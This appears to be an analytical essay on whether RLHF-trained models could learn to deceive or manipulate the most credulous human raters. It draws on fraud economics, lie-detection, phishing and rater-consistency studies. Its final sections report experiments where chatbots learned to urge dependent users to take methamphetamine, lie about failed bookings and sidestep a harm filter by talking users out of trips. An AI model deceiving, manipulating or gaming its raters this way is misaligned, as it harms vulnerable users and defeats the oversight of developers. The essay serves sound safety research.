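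In a web catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. These figures are consistent with Herley's argument but don't prove it. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has data on which emails are sent but not on which succeed. Scammers may be copying a format that once worked for somebody else. Herley's argument explains how an absurd opening could make money, whatever the scammers' reasons for using it.

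### Sellers and unsophisticated clients

The evidence on the financial industry is better. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of US financial advisers had misconduct records and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Clients could have looked up the records on a public website. Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, report that about half of the advisers who lose a job after misconduct find another in the industry within a year, and that they tend to join firms where misconduct is already more common. Matvos and Seru think some firms specialise in misconduct and attract clients who don't know the records exist or can't interpret them, while other firms serve clients who check. Misconduct was 19% more frequent in counties below the national averages for household income and college education.

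The finding on income is less certain than the one on education. An earlier version of the paper, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), found misconduct concentrated in counties with low education, elderly populations and *high* incomes. The records also depend largely on somebody noticing misconduct and complaining, so they probably understate misconduct against the clients least able to notice it.

In this account, advisers don't have to assess their clients, because firms that mistreat people lose the clients who find out and keep the ones who don't. Training is closer to this than to Herley's calculating attacker, since a behaviour can also persist in training because it is rewarded, without anyone having chosen it for that reason.

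*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reaches a related result with a theoretical model. A company selling an investment pays an agency to rate it, and can decline to buy a rating it dislikes. Sophisticated investors understand this conflict of interest. Trusting investors take the rating at face value, and a good one persuades them to buy two units instead of one. The agency gives good ratings to bad investments when the fee for doing so exceeds the expected cost to its reputation (the future profit at stake multiplied by the chance of being caught). That fee rises with the share of trusting investors. Inflated ratings should therefore be more common in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. The paper cites work by Adam Ashcraft and others finding that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing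 boom.

However, every investor sees the same inflated rating. The trusting ones make it profitable, but the agency doesn't deal honestly with the rest, so this is pooled exploitation. The market for advisers comes closer to targeting, since different clients end up with different treatment. Bolton and colleagues also don't assume that trusting investors are less able. Some may be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out, so they have little reason to check. A paid rater who earns the same whether or not an error gets through has similarly little reason to check.

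### Why investment-fraud victims often know about finance

In the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), victims of investment fraud scored higher on financial knowledge than non-victims. The researchers had expected them to score lower, as they should if fraudsters simply looked for the least knowledgeable people. The study surveyed 165 people with verified losses of at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud, and 150 randomly selected people who were not known victims. Investment-fraud victims answered 58% of eight finance questions correctly, against 41% for non-victims and 48% for the non-victims who were probably active investors. Lottery-fraud victims scored 32%, so the pattern depends on the kind of fraud.

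Who falls for fraud depends partly on who receives the offers. In a chapter of Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus (2017), *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World*, Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola analysed survey answers from 1,721 Americans aged 40 and over. When they looked only at demographic data, they found that college graduates had 42% higher odds of having fallen for investment fraud. That difference disappeared once they accounted for financial knowledge, attitudes to risk and how many kinds of fraudulent offer each person had received. Graduates received about 33% more kinds of offer than other people, and men about 36% more than women. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found in 2016 that 58% of known victims got at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32% of investors in general, though some of the victims' calls may have come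 after the fraud.

Exposure doesn't explain everything, because in Kieffer and Mottola's full analysis, people with greater financial knowledge still had slightly higher odds of being victims. Overconfidence is one possible explanation. Another is what the NASD Investor Education Foundation report calls the "expert snare", in which a con artist praises the victim's expertise and the victim then avoids asking questions that might reveal ignorance.

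By contrast, *Financial literacy and fraud vulnerability in digital finance* (2026), which uses US data from 2024, finds that people with more financial knowledge were less likely to experience fraud. The results may differ because the studies counted different people. The 2026 study covers financial fraud in general, and surveys that ask people about their own experience miss many victims. In the 2006 study, between 20% and 60% of people whose losses the researchers had already verified admitted to having been defrauded, depending on how the question was worded.

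Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, found both patterns in a single survey of 1,004 US adults. People without a high-school diploma were twice as likely as college graduates to report losing money to fraud (22% against 11%). But when the survey described an investment with a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years, 74% of people earning over $100,000 said they would definitely or probably invest, compared with 58% of those earning under $50,000. Because the survey included no sound investment for comparison, its results can't distinguish poor discernment from leniency. High earners may just be more willing to invest in anything.

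Fraudsters, then, seem to consider both how much money a person has and how easily that person will part with it. Wealth usually doesn't matter in model training, because a thumbs-up from a rich user counts the same as one from a poor user. How easily a person is persuaded should therefore affect reward in training more than it affects a fraudster's choice of victim. But the people who approve most easily may not be the ones a developer would think to protect. A confident amateur investor might approve a false claim about bonds that a complete novice would ask somebody about.

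### What a wasted attack costs a model

A fraudster loses time on a failed attack, while a model that deceives a careful evaluator loses the approval that honesty would have earned. That lost approval is the model's C. It gives the model a reason not to deceive everyone the way a spammer would, even though the model has to answer everyone anyway and a false claim takes no more effort than an honest admission.

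Herley's formulas apply exactly to the earlier example of the bug that the model cannot fix, with lost approval in place of lost time. If G is the approval gained by bluffing a trusting rater and C is the approval lost by bluffing a careful one, his condition for attacking everyone gives the same 30% threshold for bluffing the whole pool. His slope condition gives the rule for how strong a cue must be.

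The density effect also applies to models: as trusting raters become rarer, the number worth bluffing falls faster than their share does. Suppose a model can rank a trusting rater above a careful one 90% of the time. If 2% of a million conversations are with trusting raters, the model does best by bluffing about 4,500 of those 20,000 people. If the share is 0.2%, it does best by bluffing only about 40 of the 2,000. A tenfold fall in density therefore cuts the number of trusting raters bluffed by a factor of about 100. A real model's threshold would be less sharp, since the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour smooths its responses.

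Herley also suggests turning the effect against attackers by adding decoys who look like viable victims but yield nothing. Scam-baiters do this by hand when they waste a fraudster's time. The counterpart in training would be careful raters who write the way trusting ones do. In the earlier break-even case, adding a few careful raters who showed the cue would have made honesty the better policy again, even if no rater got better at spotting errors.

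### Whether a model falls into the learning trap

A model in training has several advantages over a scammer. It gets feedback on each conversation used for training, and the developer pays for its failures, so it cannot run out of money during a long run without success. It learns from all its users, while a scammer has only their own records. It also learns which kinds of people approve readily, even from its honest conversations.

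These advantages reduce the problem but don't remove it. If 2% of users were trusting, the training run sketched earlier, with 1.3 million examples, would include about 250 bluffs to them. Herley thinks a good classifier needs about that much evidence, and models have learned to target a 2% minority in an experiment where the cues were plain. If only one user in 100,000 were trusting, the same run would contain 13 conversations with trusting users and most likely no bluffs to them, in which case training could not reward the model for exploiting them.

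Fraud also claims fewer victims when people are vulnerable to different attacks. In one of Herley's examples, splitting the viable targets into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different attack, cuts the number of victims 17-fold, because the attacker faces 20 rare opportunities instead of one common one. Raters may similarly differ in whether they are credulous about medicine, law or software. But Herley's attacker has to start over with each group, while a language model may carry a habit from one subject to another, so this protection is probably weaker in training.

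### Whether a model needs its victims to select themselves

The scammer needs an absurd email because an email address reveals almost nothing about its owner, whereas a chatbot's users often describe themselves unasked. An absurd opening would also hurt a model's ratings. People who ignore a scam email do the sender no harm, but a careful user who gets a ridiculous answer gives it a thumbs-down.

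Telephone investment fraudsters are a closer comparison. The NASD Investor Education Foundation's researchers coded 128 transcripts of calls that con artists made to undercover investigators, and found 52 instances of "profiling", meaning extensive questioning to find a person's psychological weak points. One con artist told them about a woman who left every decision to God, and said he spent the first 15 minutes of each call praying with her. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could have comparable information without asking for it.

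Evaluators might still self-select even if the model does nothing to choose them. If a chatbot becomes more flattering, users who dislike flattery may leave, leaving the others to supply the feedback for the next round of training. The share of easily pleased evaluators would then rise, much as firms with bad records keep the clients who never check those records.

### Where the comparison breaks down

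A fraudster can disappear after a theft and start again under another name. A model's developer, however, may have a record of its conversations, so a single later audit can still uncover a deception that thousands of users missed, and the developer can then retrain the model.

The larger difference may be the density of victims. Herley suggests that perhaps one person in 10,000, or fewer, will fall for the Nigerian scam, because a victim has to send money to a stranger. Approving a flawed answer takes one click and usually has no immediate consequences for the evaluator. In the survey by Fontes and colleagues, 63% of people accepted an investment that was too good to be true, at least when no money was at stake. If wrongful approval of a model's answers is anywhere near as common, and honest answers do less well, then the model, like a spammer, has no need to choose its victims.

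## How much human evaluators differ from one another

Targeting particular evaluators helps a deceptive model only if evaluators differ enough in discernment or leniency. Psychologists have produced the longest series of measurements of these differences, mostly by studying people judging whether a stranger was lying.

### Judging strangers' lies

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Those averages give a d′ and a c of about 0.2 each, so the typical judge is even less discerning than inattentive C, and slightly lenient.

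An average score can hide a mix of skilled and easily fooled judges, but luck alone can also make judges appear to differ in skill. Someone who tosses a coin to judge each of 18 statements gets nine right on average, yet about one coin-tosser in 20 gets at least 13 right (72%). In a study of 100 judges, about five would therefore look like experts even if nobody had any skill.

Bond and DePaulo (2008) tried to remove this chance variation in a meta-analysis of 247 samples, with 12,704 judges and 6,060 people telling lies or truths. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*. The spread in scores due to luck shrinks with the square root of the number of statements judged, while real differences between people remain. Researchers can compare short tests with long ones to estimate how much of the spread would remain on an endlessly long test.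 Bond and DePaulo estimated that the real standard deviation in people's ability to tell lies from truths is below one percentage point.

The fitted equations suggest that differences in skill explain little of the variation in accuracy. According to Law and colleagues, the equations predict a standard deviation in accuracy of about 14 points on a test of 12 statements and 11.6 points on a test of 18. Tossing coins would produce standard deviations of 14.4 and 11.8 points.

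People differ more in their readiness to believe, which Bond and DePaulo measured as the share of statements a judge calls true, whether or not they are. For 18 statements, the equations predict a standard deviation of 12.8 points. Taking out the variance that coin-tossing would produce leaves

√(12.8² − 11.8²) ≈ 5 points.

This estimate is rough because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If it is about right and readiness to believe follows a bell curve, someone in the most trusting 2% of people would believe about 63% of lies, compared with 53% for the average person, and would also believe more truths. Trusting B, with a c of 0.8, would be nearly five standard deviations more lenient than average, so a pool of people like these judges would contain almost nobody as trusting as B.

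Speakers differed in credibility much more than judges differed in how readily they believed. In one of the experiments by Law and colleagues, the most credible speaker convinced 87% of the judges and the least credible 11%. Chance explains little of this gap because 117 people took part. If a model's evaluators resembled these judges, the model would gain far more from pooled exploitation, in which it learns to seem credible to everyone, than from finding the few who believe most readily.

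### O'Sullivan's objection

Maureen O'Sullivan, a psychologist who studied exceptional lie detectors, objected that the meta-analysis relied heavily on student judges and low-stakes lies. She thought skill depends on what the lie is about. In an article from the University of San Francisco, where she taught, she said that police officers tend to do well with lies about theft and therapists with lies about emotion. The article describes a group of "Truth Wizards" who can detect lies on video at least 80% of the time on average.

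Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, replied to O'Sullivan and to a separate critique by Pigott and Wu. Several figures from their work that year are evidence against a general talent for spotting lies. A reliability coefficient measures how consistently a test ranks people, and researchers usually want about 0.70. Law and colleagues report that Bond and DePaulo estimated it at 0.13 for ability and 0.43 for readiness to believe. Judges who were good at identifying lies were no better than others at identifying truths (the correlation was −0.09), although a general skill should help with both.

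The results also bear on O'Sullivan's two complaints. Law and colleagues say the pattern held across studies whether or not the liars could win a prize for being believed, and regardless of how experienced the judges were. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* notes that in the 2006 data, people with relevant experience, such as police officers and psychiatrists, averaged 54.5% and novices 53.3%. The results answer the complaint about experience better than the one about stakes, because a suspect who could lose their freedom has more at stake than someone who could miss out on a prize, and might give more away.

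Law and colleagues then looked for these differences themselves. They had Australian psychology students judge people speaking German, reasoning that removing the words might reveal who was good at reading voices and faces. The students scored 45%, below chance, with a reliability of 0.15. Tests of intelligence, hearing, emotional perception and personality did not predict who did well. A comparison group of German speakers scored 56%, with a reliability of 0.03. Readiness to believe was hardly more stable in these short tests, with a reliability of 0.29 among the German speakers and a negative value among the Australians.

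Some narrower skills do seem to persist. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), students watched recordings in two sessions a week apart. Their performance was highly consistent when they judged children answering yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, but not when they judged adults giving true or invented accounts. Wright and colleagues accept that existing studies show no stable differences in ability, but point out that this has been shown only for the kinds of set-up researchers have used. O'Sullivan's claim about theft and emotion also concerns narrow skills, which an average over many kinds of lie could miss.

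### Checking a claim instead of a person

The main reason to doubt that these findings carry over to AI outputs is that the judges had little to work with. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, tested whether people rely on the wrong signs of lying or whether there are few good ones. It found that people rarely used the wrong signs. Liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike that even a talented judge has little to notice.

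Someone with the right knowledge can detect faults in claims about code, facts or medicine, however sincere the writer seems. A program can fail a test, a cited case may not exist, and a dose may exceed the limit printed on the packet. Analysing content helped even with spoken statements, raising accuracy to 71% in research cited by Law and colleagues.

Differences in knowledge could matter more than differences in readiness to believe. Suppose an accountant recognises half of the false claims in a tax memo and judges the rest no better than people judge strangers' lies. The accountant would accept just over a quarter of the false claims, compared with 53% for someone who knows nothing about tax. That gap is about five times the estimated standard deviation in readiness to believe. The example is hypothetical and isn't evidence about real accountants, but the lie-detection studies give no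 reason to expect a smaller gap, because they mostly kept such knowledge out of the task.

Evaluators without that knowledge may misjudge honest answers. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* also reports that people strongly associate deception with impressions of incompetence and ambivalence. If readers of text react in the same way, an honest answer full of qualifications could look more suspect to them than a fluent bluff.

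### What phishing studies measure

Judging a model's answer is more like judging a phishing email than a stranger's face. Phishing emails impersonate a bank or an employer to steal passwords or money. Like a model's answer, they may be written to look sound, and the reader can check for some of their faults. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions*, applied signal detection theory to phishing in two online experiments, which compared deciding whether an email is phishing with deciding what to do about it. This distinction also matters for AI feedback, since a user may doubt an answer and still click thumbs-up. Canfield and colleagues suggest giving people feedback on their abilities and information about the consequences of phishing, perhaps concentrating on those who perform worst.

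People do much better on such tests than at detecting lies. Participants in *Email fraud* (2019) made the right decision on 68% of emails on average, and none got every email right. For a person with a neutral threshold, 68% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, close to careful A's. The most convincing fakes had a consistent design and appeared to come from well-known companies such as PayPal.

*It's the deceiver and the receiver* (2018), a phishing study from the University of Sydney, found that people differed in how susceptible they were when tested on 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails. Other studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether such differences lie mainly in discernment or in leniency.

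*The Geometry of Suspicion* (2026) found that participants differed mainly in their threshold for judging an email to be phishing. These thresholds varied widely, with a long tail of people at one extreme. Their d′ values, which measure how well they could tell phishing from legitimate emails, clustered at moderate to high levels. Participants who knew more about cybersecurity caught more phishing emails, but their d′ was not significantly higher, so their knowledge may have made them more suspicious of email in general. The sample was too small to identify distinct types of people.

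If AI raters were like these participants, the easily deceived ones would be fooled more because they are trusting than because they are inattentive. Their leniency would make them more likely to give an answer a thumbs-up, but it wouldn't affect which of two answers they chose.

Some evidence suggests that people also differ in d′ itself. *Email fraud* found that people who score higher on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it, were somewhat better at telling the emails apart. Sensation seeking was also modestly related to performance, but personality measures were not systematically related to it. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* (2024), which computed a d′ for each person from 40 emails, links vulnerability to older age, lower cognition and a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease. A mention of grandchildren or a pension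 in a chat can reveal a person's approximate age, so age is a possible cue, though a weak one, since many older people are careful readers.

These results don't show that a test score identifies the people who get deceived in daily life. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the phishing test to people who had agreed to long-term monitoring of their computers. These participants detected phishing about as well as the earlier online sample, and their scores agreed with what they said about their security habits. But the scores were unrelated to whether their computers contained malicious software or files, or had visited malicious addresses. Many things besides discernment affect those outcomes, including how many attacks reach a person. An evaluator's score on planted errors could likewise be a poor predictor of how well they judge a long answer at the end of a shift.

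### Raters who contradict themselves

Studies of people who rate AI systems rarely include a known right answer, so researchers often look at consistency instead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two public datasets of human ratings on 100-point scales. They measured how often the same person scored two near-identical items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of pairs in PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, and 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is.

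Some raters contradicted themselves drastically. One gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. A developer who keeps careless raters and relies on majority votes to cancel them out would therefore get more permissive labels.

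Part of the correlation may come from the scale, so it doesn't establish that the inconsistent raters are the credulous ones. A rater who scores almost everything above 90 has little room to contradict themselves by 15 points, so they count as consistent even if half of those requests are harmless. In signal detection terms, that rater could have a d′ of zero, meaning they can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Pairs in which one request was plainly worse than the other provide better evidence of error. In 8% of those judgments, the rater scored the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points.

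Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to exactly the same answer. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion, as with the greeting. Another 14 seemed to depend on which consideration came to mind. For instance, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and could have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Only four looked like failures to do the task properly. In one of these, the chatbot had merely repeated the user's prompt, and the rater scored it 1 one time and 47 another, missing an obvious flaw at least once. In most of the 44 cases, the answer had no flaw for the rater to miss.

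Perhaps the most relevant result for targeting is that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural information about the PluriHarms raters explained little or none of the difference in their consistency. A model that learned a user's age and politics would therefore have little basis for guessing whether that user was an inconsistent rater. Small effects are still possible, however, and many weak cues can add up. The raters were also judging requests supplied to them, so the data can't show whether their own writing would have revealed how consistent they were.

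Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the scoring guide and practising together. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

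The evaluators agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers commonly treat anything under 0.40 as poor. The evaluators disagreed more on answers about suicide and self-harm than on answers about attention deficit disorder, where the clinical guidelines are less prescriptive.

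Some psychiatrists scored consistently more strictly than others. The most lenient gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. On whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear, the strictest gave 92% of the answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 on this quality, the strictest gave 163 a 2.

Interviews explained this gap. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested seeing somebody. Both had read the same answers and noticed that the reminder was missing. Neither had been deceived, and better information about the answers would not have brought their scores together.

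A single leniency figure for each psychiatrist would also be misleading. The lenient psychiatrist said their first question was always whether an answer could hurt someone, so they might have judged a dangerous answer more harshly than a merely cold one. The strict psychiatrist's attitude to danger is less clear. Jafari and colleagues say their scales run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), yet they interpret this psychiatrist's very high harm scores, which averaged above 4.7, as a judgment that the answers were harmful. If 5 also meant best on the harm scales, the psychiatrist who was strictest about disclaimers was the least worried about harm.

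Three raters are too few to establish how common such differences are among psychiatrists, but the study shows that expertise doesn't guarantee a shared standard. A model that learned to add a reminder for one psychiatrist's patients and omit it for another's would be adapting to evaluators without deceiving them. It would start deceiving them if it learned, for example, which of them never checks claims about drug interactions, and the study did not test for that.

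### Raters who change during the work

The same person may also judge differently from one hour to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged strain changes what raters reward. Content moderators and safety labellers often work with disturbing material, under pressure and with little support. The paper suggests that people in that condition may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. It includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but no direct evidence that the change has happened in people who rank AI outputs.

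Their mathematics shows why a large workforce would not necessarily remove such a bias. If people make a share f of judgments under strain, and strain changes the chance of preferring the comforting answer in those judgments by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ, however many raters there are. For example, with f at one fifth and δ at 15 percentage points, an even preference becomes 53 to 47. The reward model would then score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the other. With the τ of 0.05 used in earlier examples, a fully optimised model would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 11.

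Ordinary mistakes that go in both directions cancel out as the number of judgments grows, but a shift in one direction doesn't. Raters who work for the same contractor on the same schedule may also shift together. In an example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are about as informative as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't make the average bias larger, but it makes the bias harder to measure. It could also make agreement among raters look reassuring when they have all shifted the same way.

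A model receives the prompt but no information about how tired the rater is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the effect to be strongest on prompts about distress, loneliness or loss, which may themselves add to the strain. If they are right, the model could use the topic to predict when raters are most likely to prefer a comforting response. It could then become less candid with distressed users without learning anything about individual raters.

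### Why disagreement doesn't identify the credulous

Two evaluators can thus disagree because one of them missed a fault, applies a different standard, is in a passing state of mind or has no opinion. One way to separate error from values is to tell the rater the relevant fact and ask again. If a rater approved a legal memo but withdraws the approval on learning that a cited case doesn't exist, the approval was an error. The strict psychiatrist would presumably still give the chatbot a 2 after being reminded that it never claimed to be a therapist.

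Even when every disagreement is about a plain fact, the rate of disagreement can mislead us about which raters are the least discerning. For the three invented raters, suppose half of the outputs are flawed and any two raters form their impressions of an output independently.

| Pair of raters | How often they disagree | How often both approve a flawed output |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful A's | 43% | 10% |
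| Two trusting B's | 33% | 38% |
| Two inattentive C's | 49% | 19% |
| One A and one B | 45% | 19% |

The trusting B's disagree with each other least, because they approve most things, and they are by far the most likely to let a flawed output through together. A developer who measured quality by agreement among annotators, one of the two common checks that Coyne describes, would therefore rate a team of B's above a team of A's with the same discernment. In a team of mostly B's, the few A's would disagree with their colleagues most, so a developer who removed such outliers would remove the careful raters first.

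## Training experiments with a minority of gullible users

Developers can't easily tell which evaluators are credulous, but a model might learn to identify them during training because its reward depends on their ratings. Williams and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, a small minority of whom were designed to be gullible. They call these users "gameable", meaning a chatbot can get positive feedback from them through harmful behaviour.

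### The simulated users and their ratings

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters and some safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations for it, and none appeared twice in the same run.

The openings covered four settings. The therapy chatbot (*therapy-talk*) and the booking tool with its hidden error (*booking-assistance*) came up earlier. In *action-advice*, the user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as skipping a prescribed medicine. In *political-questions*, the user asks about a political topic in words that reveal their views.

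A second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 on the user's behalf. It assigned a probability to every possible rating, and the reward was the weighted average, so a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 gave a reward of 7.4. The rater was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three settings and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in action-advice, because Llama's ratings there weren't realistic enough.

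The rater's instructions described what the user wanted. When the topic was overspending, for example, the rater was told that a gullible user hoped the chatbot would approve of the spending, while any other user hoped it would advise against it.

In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of new conversations, and the researchers ranked them by reward. They treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that uses separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs, to make replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. The updated chatbot started the next round, and this continued until the ratings stopped rising.

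### What the chatbot learned when every user was gullible

The researchers first made all users' feedback gameable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, despite the model's earlier safety training. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wanted to take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

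In booking-assistance, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if no error had occurred. In action-advice, it left out the dangers of what the user was considering. In political-questions, it often agreed with users from the start, and it came to endorse even their most extreme opinions.

The booking lies are pooled exploitation, because the same lie works on everybody. Therapy-talk is different, because many people who describe an addiction to a therapist would welcome hard advice. Williams and colleagues therefore used therapy-talk to test targeting.

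### A minority of 2%

For this test, the chatbot received notes about each user that stood in for a memory of earlier conversations. The notes gave the user's name, age, job and history, followed by two character traits. Gullible users' traits suggested that they depended on the chatbot and were ready to be convinced by it, while other users' traits suggested that they were independent.

When only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the team's LessWrong forum post about the work, adds that the share of gullible users had almost no effect on how harmfully the chatbot treated them.

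To illustrate the switch, Williams and colleagues presented one invented user twice to a chatbot trained with 10% gullible users. The user, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, could hardly stay awake at work and asked whether a small amount would get him through the week. When notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it congratulated him on the three days and suggested exercise or meditation. This is targeted exploitation in the full sense, because his message and the rest of the notes were identical.

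### How the 2% entered the training data

The difficulty of the 2% test depends on how many gullible users contributed to training. Williams and colleagues sampled 160 openings per environment in each round and kept the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked conversations. They don't say how they drew the 2%, or whether they ranked gullible users' conversations together with everyone else's.

Even the size of a round is unclear. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes it as 160 conversations in total, which would include about three gullible users. The LessWrong post mentions thousands per round, which is closer to 160 for each of therapy-talk's 12 topics. That would make 1,920 in total, about 38 of them with gullible users. At that rate, the 3,200 openings for each topic would last 20 rounds, so a full run would include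 at most about 770 conversations with gullible users. That is in the range of Herley's estimate for a fraudster learning to recognise victims.

The method of ranking matters more. If the researchers ranked all 160 conversations on a topic together, a 2% minority could fill far more than 2% of the top sixteenth, as calculated earlier. Gullible users could also be overrepresented in the bottom sixteenth, which supplies the examples of what to avoid, because the chatbot at first gives everyone sound advice and they dislike it. Three of them could supply nearly a third of those examples.

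If the researchers instead ranked each type of user separately, gullible users would have supplied only about 2% of the examples. The result would then be stronger evidence that being rare doesn't protect people.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* argues that the number of gullible users matters more than their share, just as a language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. The paper's finding that the share made little difference fits this argument. But it would also fit a joint ranking, which favours users who give extreme ratings, however few they are.

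### Which cues were enough

In the test where 2% of users were gullible, the notes identified those users almost explicitly. An appendix to the paper reports tests with other cues, in which half of the users were gullible.

| What distinguished gullible users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the message, such as asking whether a few cigarettes would be so terrible | Harmful behaviour towards gullible users, faster than with character traits |
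| Faint hints in the message | Struggled to tell users apart after one message, but had no trouble after two |
| A favourite colour, red for gullible users and blue for the others | Harmful behaviour towards gullible users, faster than with character traits |
| Nothing at first, because both types opened identically | Harm in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with others |

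In the colour test, a gullible user's notes might mention a lucky red armband, while another user's notes might mention a blue stress ball. Colour has nothing to do with gullibility, yet the chatbot learned to target gullible users sooner from colour than from a description of a gullible person. Williams and colleagues suggest that such a description may make the model more careful at first, so that it tries harmful replies less often. If so, removing all psychological details from a chatbot's memory would not reliably prevent targeting and might even speed it up.

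The chatbot only had to learn a cue that correlated with high ratings for encouragement, not what makes a person easy to mislead. After training, the cue was almost enough on its own to change the chatbot's advice. When someone who had never tried methamphetamine asked whether to start, the chatbot advised strongly against it. After the researchers added two lines of character traits, with no name or history, it recommended the drug.

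### Recognising a gullible user from the conversation

When both types of user opened with the same words, the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued. Its success can be put on the scale used earlier for evaluators. Treating gullible users as the signal and a harmful reply as the chatbot's verdict gives

d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.20) ≈ 1.5,

which is better than careful A's ability to spot flawed answers. The true figure could be higher, because the AI judge that measured harm missed some of it. Unless the judge knew that a user was gullible, it didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful. Williams and colleagues estimate that this limited the harm it could record to about 85% of conversations.

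The chatbot wrongly treated 20% of ordinary users as gullible and missed 25% of gullible ones. Error rates this close make sense if the two types are equally common and the chatbot gains about as much from encouraging a gullible user as it loses from encouraging an ordinary one.

If only a small minority of users were gullible, the same habits would be a poor way to earn reward. If 2% were gullible and the chatbot still encouraged 75% of them and 20% of other users, then 93% of the people it encouraged would be ordinary users who disliked the encouragement. Herley's slope condition gives an idea of how far these rates would have to fall. If gains and losses were equal, encouraging harm would increase reward only when the user's words were at least 49 times as common among gullible users as among others. A chatbot with a d′ of 1.5 that followed this rule would encourage 3–4% of gullible users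 and fewer than one in 2,000 of the rest.

The experiments show that a chatbot can target a rare group when the cues identifying its members are obvious, and a common group when the cues are faint. They don't show that it can target a rare group using faint cues, which is probably the more usual situation in a real product. Longer conversations could partly compensate for faint cues by giving the chatbot more evidence about each person.

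### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues were surprised by how hard it was to suppress the harmful behaviour. They first mixed in examples from public collections of safety judgments. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour decreased only slightly. One possible reason is that most safety examples concern other kinds of request, so a chatbot can learn to refuse those and still encourage a gambler.

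In the second approach, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried adding the removed conversations to the bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to divert people from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip, even though the filter had access to the error message and its instructions explicitly named hiding an error as an example of deception. The new behaviour was also harder for users to discover, because someone who decides against a trip may never learn that the booking tool was broken, whereas a traveller with a false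 confirmation finds out on arriving at the hotel.

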